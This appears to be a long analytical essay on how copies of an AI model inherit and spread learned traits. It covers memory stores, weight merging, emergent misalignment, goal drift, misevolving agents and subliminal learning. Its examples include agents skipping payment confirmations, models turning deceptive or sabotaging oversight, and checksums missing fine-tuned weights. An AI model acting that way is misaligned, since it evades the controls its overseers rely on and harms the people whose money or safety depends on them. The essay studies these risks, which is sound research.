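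*Doc-to-LoRA* speeds up the process with a second network that reads a context and directly produces an adapter. In one test, it transferred visual information from a model that can process images to a text-only model, which could then classify images. So information can pass from one model to another without anyone putting it into words.

All these methods are approximate. The student may match the teacher closely on questions like those in training but differ on others, and nobody can check every question. But once training is over, computers can copy the student's weights exactly, including any mistakes it learned.

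### Merging the weights of several copies

Developers can also combine what several copies have learned by doing arithmetic on their weights. Let W₀ be a matrix in the original checkpoint, and W₁ and W₂ the same matrix in two fine-tuned copies. A simple merge is

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each copy's change to include. If one weight was originally 0.50, and the copies have changed it to 0.54 and 0.48, setting both λs to one half gives the average, 0.51. Setting both to one adds the two changes in full and gives 0.52.

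Merging models by averaging their weights generally requires copies with a common origin. Two models trained separately may use the weight in a given position for different purposes, in which case the average means very little. Instances from one checkpoint start with the same weights, so they are good candidates for merging.

Averaging two copies' weights doesn't reliably average their behaviour. If one copy always asks for confirmation and the other always skips it, the merged model might ask half the time, nearly always or hardly ever, because each layer's output passes through further calculations that don't respond in proportion to it. Changes can also interfere with each other, as when the same weight has risen in one copy and fallen in the other for unrelated reasons. Developers therefore have to test the merged model to learn how it behaves.

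The correct sum of two adapters is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, which can have twice the rank of either. If a developer instead averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, their product contains terms such as B₁A₂, which neither copy learned.

The merged file doesn't record which copy a behaviour came from. If the company starts all later instances from it, they will have the same mixture, which leaves less variation for selection to act on.

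### Which deployed systems keep memory

Memory is now a common feature of AI products. Since April 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to save facts when a user asks. A year later, it began to draw on past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, announced a more capable version that updates memories over time. This version went first to paying users in the United States.

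These memories belong to an account, so a conversation can inherit memories from the same person's earlier conversations but not from a stranger's. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can confine memory to one project or start a temporary chat that creates no memories. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though OpenAI says the summary may be incomplete.

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from files and connected apps. If a habit is stored in several carriers, a company may likewise have to remove it from each one to erase it from its instances.

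In Claude Code, the notes that Claude writes for itself apply to one code project on one machine. Anthropic's hosted agents can share memory much more widely. Anthropic's product announcement *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can use the same store, and suggests that an organisation might have one store that agents can only read and others for individual users that agents can also change. In the announcement, Rakuten, a Japanese customer, claims that memory reduced its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. The announcement doesn't describe how Rakuten measured this, but the claim shows why companies want later instances to inherit memory.

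Dreaming goes further by looking for lessons across many agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says dreaming can find both recurring mistakes and ways of working that several agents have converged on. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first.

These products give some support to the view that whoever makes the copies decides what is inherited. Developers can make a store read-only, and users can turn memory off. But the defaults favour inheritance. Claude Code keeps notes unless the user stops it, and an agent can write to any attached store unless the developer says otherwise. Once the developer has attached a store with the default setting, each lesson passes on unless somebody intervenes.

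### Whether any system changes its weights in use

Dreaming changes only text. Alex Albert of Anthropic told VentureBeat that it doesn't change the model itself, according to Claw Times. OpenAI may train its models on people's chats and memories if they leave the relevant setting on, though it excludes business accounts by default. A lesson from one person's chats could therefore reach a later model that everyone uses, but only through a new round of training.

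Cursor has made that process much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates its Composer model from real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the result and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies to the improved model.

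The new weights can also contain habits that nobody wanted. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the training didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The ten office instances learned almost the opposite for a similar reason, since both habits helped with what the company measured. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Otherwise, new versions would have kept asking more questions and making fewer edits.

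Cursor did something similar earlier with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor one and a half to two hours, while it says most other providers release a new model only every few months.

In both cases, what the instances learn goes into one shared file, so no instance has its own weights to pass on. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would let different groups of copies diverge. Inc. Russia reports that a startup called Trajectory already sells automatic retraining to companies that run their own open-source models. Two customers who start with the same model could then end up with different weights, and each would start its later instances from its own version.

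The closest example of an instance changing its own weights comes from a November 2026 preprint described by The Rio Times. Researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of maths problems with graded answers and tools for writing code, but switched off the tools for training. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began from the original weights, so improvements did not carry over between sessions. The newspaper found no independent replication, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

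Among copies of one widely used model, the differences that later sessions inherit are mostly in text. Two people who use the same version of ChatGPT or Composer normally use the same weights, which partly supports the claim that exact copying leaves no differences to inherit. But the claim is narrow, because their next sessions may start with quite different notes.

### Carriers, copies and checksums

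A restored backup is an instance that the owner restarts from an earlier saved state. The entries for forks apply when the owner copies every carrier.

| Carrier | Fresh start | Fork | Restored backup | How exact the transfer is | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | No | Yes | As it was at the backup | Exact for the full text, but a summary loses detail | Yes |
| Cached activations | No | Yes, or the machine recomputes them | As at the backup, or the machine recomputes them | Exact if copied, nearly so if recomputed | No, but people can read the text behind them |
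| Memory store | No, unless someone attaches it | Yes, as a separate copy or a shared store | Old notes if the backup includes them, otherwise today's | Exact for the text, less so for behaviour | Yes |
| Skills, instructions and agent code | Only the original version | Yes | Old version if the backup includes it, otherwise today's | Exact for the files, and code is more reliable than instructions | Yes, though long programs take effort |
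| Adapter | No | Yes | Old version if the backup includes it | Exact, if the main weights are the same | No |
| Fully fine-tuned weights | Only if they have replaced the original checkpoint | Yes | As they were at the backup | Exact | No |

A checksum on the original checkpoint doesn't cover the context, the cache, the memory store, the agent code or a separate adapter, because these are outside the checkpoint file. It can detect fine-tuning only if someone runs it on the weights the instance loads. If an engineer checks the original file in storage while the instances run on a fine-tuned one, the check will pass.

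The company could add checksums for the agent code and the adapter, which would work well if neither is supposed to change between releases. A checksum on the memory store would fail whenever an instance saved a note, including notes the company wants it to save.

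## Whether experience changes goals or only knowledge and skill

If a company could keep an AI's goals in one file and everything it learns in another, inherited learning would pose little risk. The company could lock the goals file and let the AI's instances learn, fork and write back freely.

Finnveden agreed with this when a reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked why such an AI would need an institution to keep it stable. He replied that people could preserve its goals by storing the file with enough redundancy and error correction, and that most of his proposed measures against drift would then be irrelevant. But he had mostly been imagining an AI whose values, like human ones, are spread over many habits and rules of thumb.

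If an AI's goals are not stored separately from its knowledge, they can't be locked while the knowledge changes. For example, an office instance might have a rule of thumb about not bothering the manager over small sums. The rule is partly knowledge of the manager and partly a judgement about how much the manager's say matters, so experience that revises one can easily revise the other.

Current language models keep goals only partly separate from knowledge and skill. A developer can write a goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and its wording will stay the same however much the instance learns. But the weights determine how the model interprets those instructions and what it does where they give no guidance. Developers don't reserve any part of the weights for goals, so training can change goals and skills together.

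### The same words with a different meaning

Some part of the system has to apply a locked goal to actual events, and that part has to learn. Suppose the goals file tells an instance to get confirmation for any payment that can't be undone. Write g for this rule and d for the instance's way of describing events, which includes its idea of what can be undone. When an event x occurs, the instance acts on

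g(d(x))

Error correction keeps g the same, but learning can change d. At first, the instance might treat every bank transfer as permanent and ask about all of them. After a few months, it learns that the bank can often recall a transfer within 24 hours, so it describes transfers as reversible and stops asking, although the rule has not changed.

If recalls nearly always succeed, the instance's new idea of "undone" reflects a better understanding of the rule. But if they fail three times in ten, the company has lost a protection it wanted. Someone has to decide whether the new idea still serves the rule's purpose.

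The company could also lock d, but then the instance could not deal sensibly with a payment method invented later. As a compromise, the company could store a thousand past payments with the correct decision for each, and require every later version of the instance to decide them the same way. This would catch a changed concept that affects familiar cases, but not one that affects only new cases, which are the reason the instance has to learn.

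### Habits, shortcuts and goals

An instance that skips confirmations may or may not have a new goal. Something in its context, such as an email urging speed, may be influencing it temporarily. It may have learned a shortcut while still wanting correct payments, as the company does. Or it may have come to care less about the company's control over its money, which would affect everything it does.

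Clearing the context, along with any notes that would restore it, will reveal a temporary influence, because the instance will go back to asking.

To test whether an instance skips confirmations only to save time, the company could make them instant. An instance that skipped only for speed would then have no reason to skip, but it may continue if the habit is in its weights. Continued skipping therefore doesn't prove that the instance has a goal of avoiding confirmation.

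A better test is to make skipping difficult. Suppose the company changes its payment software so that the old way of skipping the check no longer works, but an unusual series of steps still would. An instance that skips only out of habit should fail, while one that wants to avoid the check has a reason to look for the new route. The company should also look at how the instance behaves in other work, such as whether it now deletes files without asking.

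In all of these cases, a fork inherits the behaviour if it receives whatever carries it. The cases differ in how far the behaviour is likely to spread to other tasks. A payment shortcut mostly affects payments, while a changed goal could affect tasks that nobody thought to test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some recommended violence as a quick way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

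In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment and extended the finding to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the replies. Wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers to the same questions didn't, so the content of the answers caused the misalignment, not fine-tuning itself.

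The erosion of a model's training to refuse harmful requests can't fully explain why fine-tuning makes it misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received such training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the grader rewarded bad advice.

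The result closest to the office example was milder. When OpenAI's researchers trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A company that rewards its instances for finishing tasks quickly might similarly make them less honest without leading them to talk about destroying humanity.

Later studies have found the broad effect in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models separately on medical, financial and sports data, then asked each model 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

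A model might in principle be able to learn a narrow lesson without the broad change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do this by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly, so the broad effect depends on what the model was like beforehand as well as on the lesson.

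### Characters learned before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues think the model learned the bad behaviour before fine-tuning. Its original training text includes villains, cynics and sarcastic advisers, and the model learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes these characters more active because they help the model predict that advice. They then affect its answers on other subjects.

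To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment in four models with published weights. Strengthening single features made as many as 62% of answers misaligned, and weakening them returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

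Neither picture of how goals are stored fully fits these results. The change is broad, as one would expect if values consist of many connected habits. But a few features control much of it, so there may be something for engineers to lock.

Attempts to prevent training from making a model misaligned have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares two methods. The gentler one penalises a model during training for using the unwanted features. In one published attempt, the misalignment had returned despite the penalty by the second pass through the data, and in another the model came to represent the same trait in a different way. The stricter method removes the relevant directions from the model's activations, and the misalignment did not return on a second pass. That is encouraging, but two passes through a small dataset are a short test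 compared with years of varied work.

The features could at least provide a warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data in different proportions. Visible misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. The villain-like feature became more active when only 5% was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. If the company fine-tuned its checkpoint on records from all 100 office instances, about a tenth of the records would come from the ten that skip confirmations. A test of the model's answers might find nothing wrong even if its activations had begun to change. But skipping a confirmation is much less clearly wrong than giving dangerous medical advice, so the proportions at which these changes appear could be quite different.

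### Recovery, exceptions and doubts

Emergent misalignment is sometimes easy to reverse, whereas a lasting change of goals should be hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps on at most 200 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

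The recovery was incomplete, since some bad behaviours were still above their original level on a wider set of tests after 180 steps. The model that had recovered through health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one that had recovered through secure code. Training on a different subject may have suppressed the broader bad behaviour while leaving more of the insecure coding in place. A company that retrained its instances on unrelated good behaviour might similarly get honest answers from instances that still sometimes skip confirmations.

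Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that either the misalignment or the recovery is robust. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, recovery took about 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when they returned to the bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

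Their result weakens the claim that recovery is easy, but it gives no reason to expect stability, because the model changed in whichever direction they trained it. They call the effect brittle and superficial, and it may be, but every fork will inherit even a superficial change in the weights. They also tested only one model, so their results don't establish how others behave.

Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code had the broad effect only on versions specialised for programming. Training on bad financial advice did affect the general-purpose Qwen-2.5 model that Rao and colleagues used. A model that resists one narrow lesson may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

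The most systematic comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

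If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

The score is the share of the possible worsening that happened. A model that goes from deceiving in 50% of its answers to 75% scores 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and showed no clear relation to model size.

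Both extreme results call for some caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8's conduct may have been unaffected because the researchers trained only adapters, which left important parts of its unusual architecture untouched, so its score doesn't show that full fine-tuning would leave its conduct unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

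One study found that the usual tests can miss a change. On the eight questions that many earlier studies used, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero. But wider tests showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and deception increased in every model, though only trivially in Qwen3.8. An owner may therefore learn very little about how a fine-tuned instance will treat a supplier by asking whether it would like to rule the world.

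All these experiments show changes in behavior, mostly in answers to single questions. They don't show a model pursuing a new aim over time and finding new ways to reach it. The training was also unusually harmful, since researchers deliberately chose thousands of harmful examples. There is good evidence that training a model's weights on one subject can change its behavior far beyond that subject, but weaker evidence that ordinary work would have this effect.

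### A written goal under pressure

Tests on long tasks more closely resemble a separate goals file. The goal is a sentence in the system prompt, which stays unchanged in the context while the agent works. Researchers measure whether the agent's actions depart from the goal, and they call such departures goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required buying different stocks. Over 30 quarters, the agent received news and emails favouring the other goal, though none explicitly told it to change. The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, and compared it with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% without pressure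 to 60% with it would give a drift score of 0.2.

Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt just stated the goal of profit. They were much lower when it told the agent to pursue only profit and ignore emissions completely. Some of the apparent drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction. A fund manager whose pension clients keep writing about pollution might also conclude that they want it taken into account.

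In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it kept a few shares that it should have sold. All the agents were worse at selling shares they had bought earlier than at buying the right new ones.

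To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they filled the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the agents that had drifted most tended to keep producing nonsense. This suggests that an agent copies the pattern of its past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

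If that is right, goal drift in the context is closer to habit than to a change of mind. An office instance that has skipped 40 confirmations in one session might skip the next because the transcript is full of earlier skips. Since the weights stay the same, a session with an empty context begins without the drift.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund-manager test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the same kind of pressure, they showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. This is good evidence of stability, at least for a clearly worded goal.

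The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted from its goal, and had the model continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, when allowed to reason at length first, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. In a longer version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

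Many of the models that failed the longer version put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent's instructions were to use its whole budget. It could also be poor execution by an agent that still has the right goal, and a score based on the portfolio doesn't distinguish between the two.

In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the agent's goal from seeking profit to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, following their history even though the locked file contained the correct goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

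The results also depended on the job. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the prompt, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift after taking over a drifted transcript under pressure. The scores measure how closely an agent follows its written goal, whether or not that goal is good, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case.

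All these goals came from a prompt. Neither study tested goals acquired in training, which Arike and colleagues point out might behave differently.

### Notes, tools and self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that keep what they learn. It uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise while an agent improves itself, without an attacker or deliberately bad training data.

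In one experiment, an agent based on a large Qwen programming model worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised its successful strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

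The weights were the same throughout, so the model had not lost the ability to refuse. But the experiment compared an agent with memories to one without any, so it can't show whether the agent had learned a careless attitude or whether a long list of coding tips made every request look like routine programming. Harmless notes of the same length would have been a useful control.

Another experiment closely resembles the office example. Researchers wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which some action had earned good ratings, then gave each agent a new case where that action would be harmful. Averaged over seven models, agents with these memories gave an unsafe response about 72% of the time, and a reminder to think independently reduced this to 51%. The same models gave no unsafe responses without the memories.

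One simulated service agent shows how such a shortcut can begin. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds of conversation. Then it gave a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had associated refunds with good ratings and was offering them much too freely. Nothing suggests that it had lost the goal of serving the business. It was pursuing ratings as a misleading sign of good service. The ten office instances could have learned to skip confirmations in the same way, from a few fast payments that nobody complained about.

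Agents can also become less safe through the tools they write. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task and then a similar one with a hidden risk, such as unpacking a file that could overwrite others. In about 65% of cases, the agent reused a vulnerable tool or used a sound one carelessly. This looks like a lack of skill. When agents examined outside code containing hidden malicious instructions, even the best model refused only 7% of it. Telling that model to check for safety raised the figure to 69%, which suggests that it could often notice the danger but wasn't checking for it.

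In another case, an automatic search improved an agent's workflow by having it write three answers and choose among them. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers, and the harmful ones could be more detailed. The search changed the system's conduct, though it could not have changed the goals in the weights. If the company copies the whole system, new instances will inherit that conduct.

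Only self-training altered the weights. Models that invented programming problems and learned from solving them became less safe, even though the problems were harmless. The decline was gradual over 200 steps, unlike the service agent's sudden change. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. This decline is harder to dismiss as a passing influence than the memory results are. It might still be forgetting rather than a change in goals, since the model practised programming but not refusing.

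Later work has focused on attacks. Lin and colleagues tested 40 harmful inputs on Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself, and found that all 40 persisted in later sessions. Hermes's security scanner blocked only one. Because an attacker supplied these inputs, the experiment shows that changes last, but not how often ordinary work produces them.

### What would settle the question

On this evidence, the ten office instances most likely learned to skip confirmations as a shortcut, because tasks then finish sooner. They show no sign of avoiding oversight elsewhere. If the habit is in their notes, removing the notes should remove it. If the company trains it into the weights, a broader change is more likely, and testing only payments would be a mistake.

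A more decisive experiment would start many instances from one checkpoint and give them months of ordinary work. Half would earn approval for speed and half for accuracy, but both groups would have the same tasks and equally long notes. Researchers would then test every instance on unrelated jobs, with and without its memories, and repeat the experiment with several model families. They would also block the usual shortcuts to see whether any instance looked for new ones.

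If the instances rewarded for speed still avoided oversight on unrelated jobs after losing their context and notes, and found new ways to do it, that would be strong evidence that experience had changed their goals. If they differed from the others only in how they handled familiar tasks, experience would have changed only their knowledge and skill. Researchers would also have to rule out a general loss of ability by testing for it separately, as Domingues and colleagues did.

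*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a related experiment to test whether a model misaligned by fine-tuning has adopted a worse character or lost some of its ability to keep characters apart. Researchers could train a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in many different characters exactly as it did before. If its ordinary character still became harmful, damage to its other characters could not be the cause.

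Whether engineers can build something like Finnveden's goals file is a separate question, which they could test directly. They would block the features that control misalignment, let the model learn a demanding job for a long time, and compare it with an unrestricted copy. If it learned the job equally well and its behaviour outside the job stayed the same, they would have separated much of what matters about its goals from its learning. The attempt would have failed if the bad behaviour returned through other features, as it did with the gentler penalties.

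## How learned traits pass from one instance to another

The company can decide whether to fork one of the ten instances that skip confirmations, but it has less control over what those ten pass to the other ninety, which are already running. An instance can pick up the habit by reading another's notes or messages, or by being trained on text another instance wrote, without anyone deciding to copy the habit.

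If this happens often, then to control what later instances inherit, the company would have to control what its instances read and what text developers train them on, as well as forks and write-back.

### Descent and sideways transfer

A trait passes by descent when a new instance gets it from the instance or file it starts from, as with a fork or write-back. It passes sideways when an instance gets it from one it isn't descended from. Biologists call these vertical and horizontal transmission.

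Sideways transfer, like an adapter that every instance shares, can spread a trait and remove heritable variation at the same time. If ten instances write a shortcut they learned into a memory store that all 100 instances read, the other 90 may start using it too, which leaves no difference for their descendants to inherit.

If each team of ten instances has its own store, sharing can instead create lasting differences between teams. If only one team's store contains the shortcut, a new instance that joins that team will read the note. Even if the company forked it from an instance that asks, it may start skipping and so resemble its team more than its parent.

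Sideways transfer also makes resets less effective. Suppose a company resets each instance once a week, on different days, and each instance with a certain habit passes it to two others before its own reset. The habit will spread until few instances are left to learn it, even though none keeps it for more than a week at a time. If each instance passes it to fewer than one other on average, the habit will die out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

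### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that when developers train one model on another's output, a trait can pass between them through text that has nothing to do with that trait. If traits can also pass this way through instances' notes and messages, a company won't be able to stop them from spreading by reading the text and deleting whatever it doesn't want other instances to learn.

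In their main experiment, the researchers told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, in a system prompt, that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. They did not give the student the system prompt. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no such rise.

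Code and written reasoning could carry traits too, and the traits could be harmful. In one test, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions.

When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the answers, GPT-4.1 nano picked up much less of the trait, so the order of the numbers mattered. When they put the number lists in a model's context without training on them, the model did not pick up the trait at all. A memory store of harmless text is therefore unlikely to pass on a hidden trait in this way unless someone later trains a model on it.

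It is less clear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in studies of preferences have all favoured the thing being tested. A student that names the owl may have learned to like owls, or owls may come to mind more easily.

### Why a shared starting model helps

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers could pass on a liking for owls. The model's liking for owls equals a, and the number it writes equals a + b. Two copies start with the same weights. Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls raises its a by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.1. The other copy, the student, then learns to write the teacher's number. This training raises the student's a and b by 0.05 each, because both weights affect the number equally. The student therefore gains half of the teacher's increase in liking for owls without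 seeing anything about owls.

In a different model, the number might equal b + c. A student of this kind could match the teacher's numbers without changing a.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and let the teacher take one small training step Δ, so that its weights become θ + Δ. For any input x, write J(x) for the table of numbers that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is approximately

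δ = η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]Δ

where η sets the size of the step, E is the average over the training inputs and ᵀ means that the rows and columns are swapped. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply each entry of δ by the matching entry of Δ and add up the results:

Δ · δ = η E[‖J(x)Δ‖²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's training has changed its outputs on the student's inputs, whatever those inputs are about. The step Δ improved the teacher's score on its own training task, so a small enough step with a positive component along Δ also improves the student's score on that task.

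The theorem covers a single tiny training step, while real fine-tuning takes many larger ones. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment the teacher got its trait from a prompt, which left its weights unchanged. The theorem explains why transfer between models with the same starting weights is possible, but it doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer.

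Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied models' activations to explain the prompted case. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt such as "You love cats." This difference is a steering vector, which pushes the model towards the trait when added to its activations. A teacher with no special prompt passed on the trait if the researchers added this vector while it wrote its numbers, and a teacher with the prompt passed on almost nothing if they removed it. During fine-tuning, the student developed a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait.

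This account helps predict which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. In one of their models, adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never made the model name the animal, and none of those four traits passed to the student either. On this account, transfer between different models is weak because the same push can affect their numbers quite differently.

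### How robust the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues are the main sceptics. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they reproduced subliminal learning in smaller models with published weights, but found that it was fragile and depended on the rank of the adapter they trained. A liking for cats passed best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

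Whether a student model showed its teacher's trait also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen model was fine-tuned on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, under a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With Qwen's usual prompt, it did so in only 0.9%. Fine-tuning had mostly tied the trait to the words present during training.

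Later work has contradicted some of these limits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained the effect in Pythia-160M, a small model with 160 million weights, while fine-tuning all of them. They also obtained it with the simplest training algorithm, which had not worked for Blank and colleagues, but only with a much higher learning rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only similar networks connect the same biases to the same patterns in the numbers. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training text, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

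| What teacher and student had in common | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same trained model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial random weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer happened in every group, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but transfer was far stronger between copies of the same trained model. The larger effects between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

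The advantage of a shared model largely disappears when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in context distillation, and not just from its text. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, preferences passed from teacher to student in all four groups, with no consistent advantage for copies of the same model. In a test with larger models and other model families, a liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal words even when the text never mentions animals. Leaving animal words out of the calculation greatly reduced the transfer.

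This kind of training also needs less text. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning have usually used tens of thousands of examples. With the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect by reusing a few hundred passages.

Transfer is also imprecise. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up traits related to the teacher's trait, sometimes more strongly than the trait itself. Nief and colleagues noticed something similar when students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine. A company that tested only for the original trait could miss a related one.

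### What copies of one checkpoint could pass to each other

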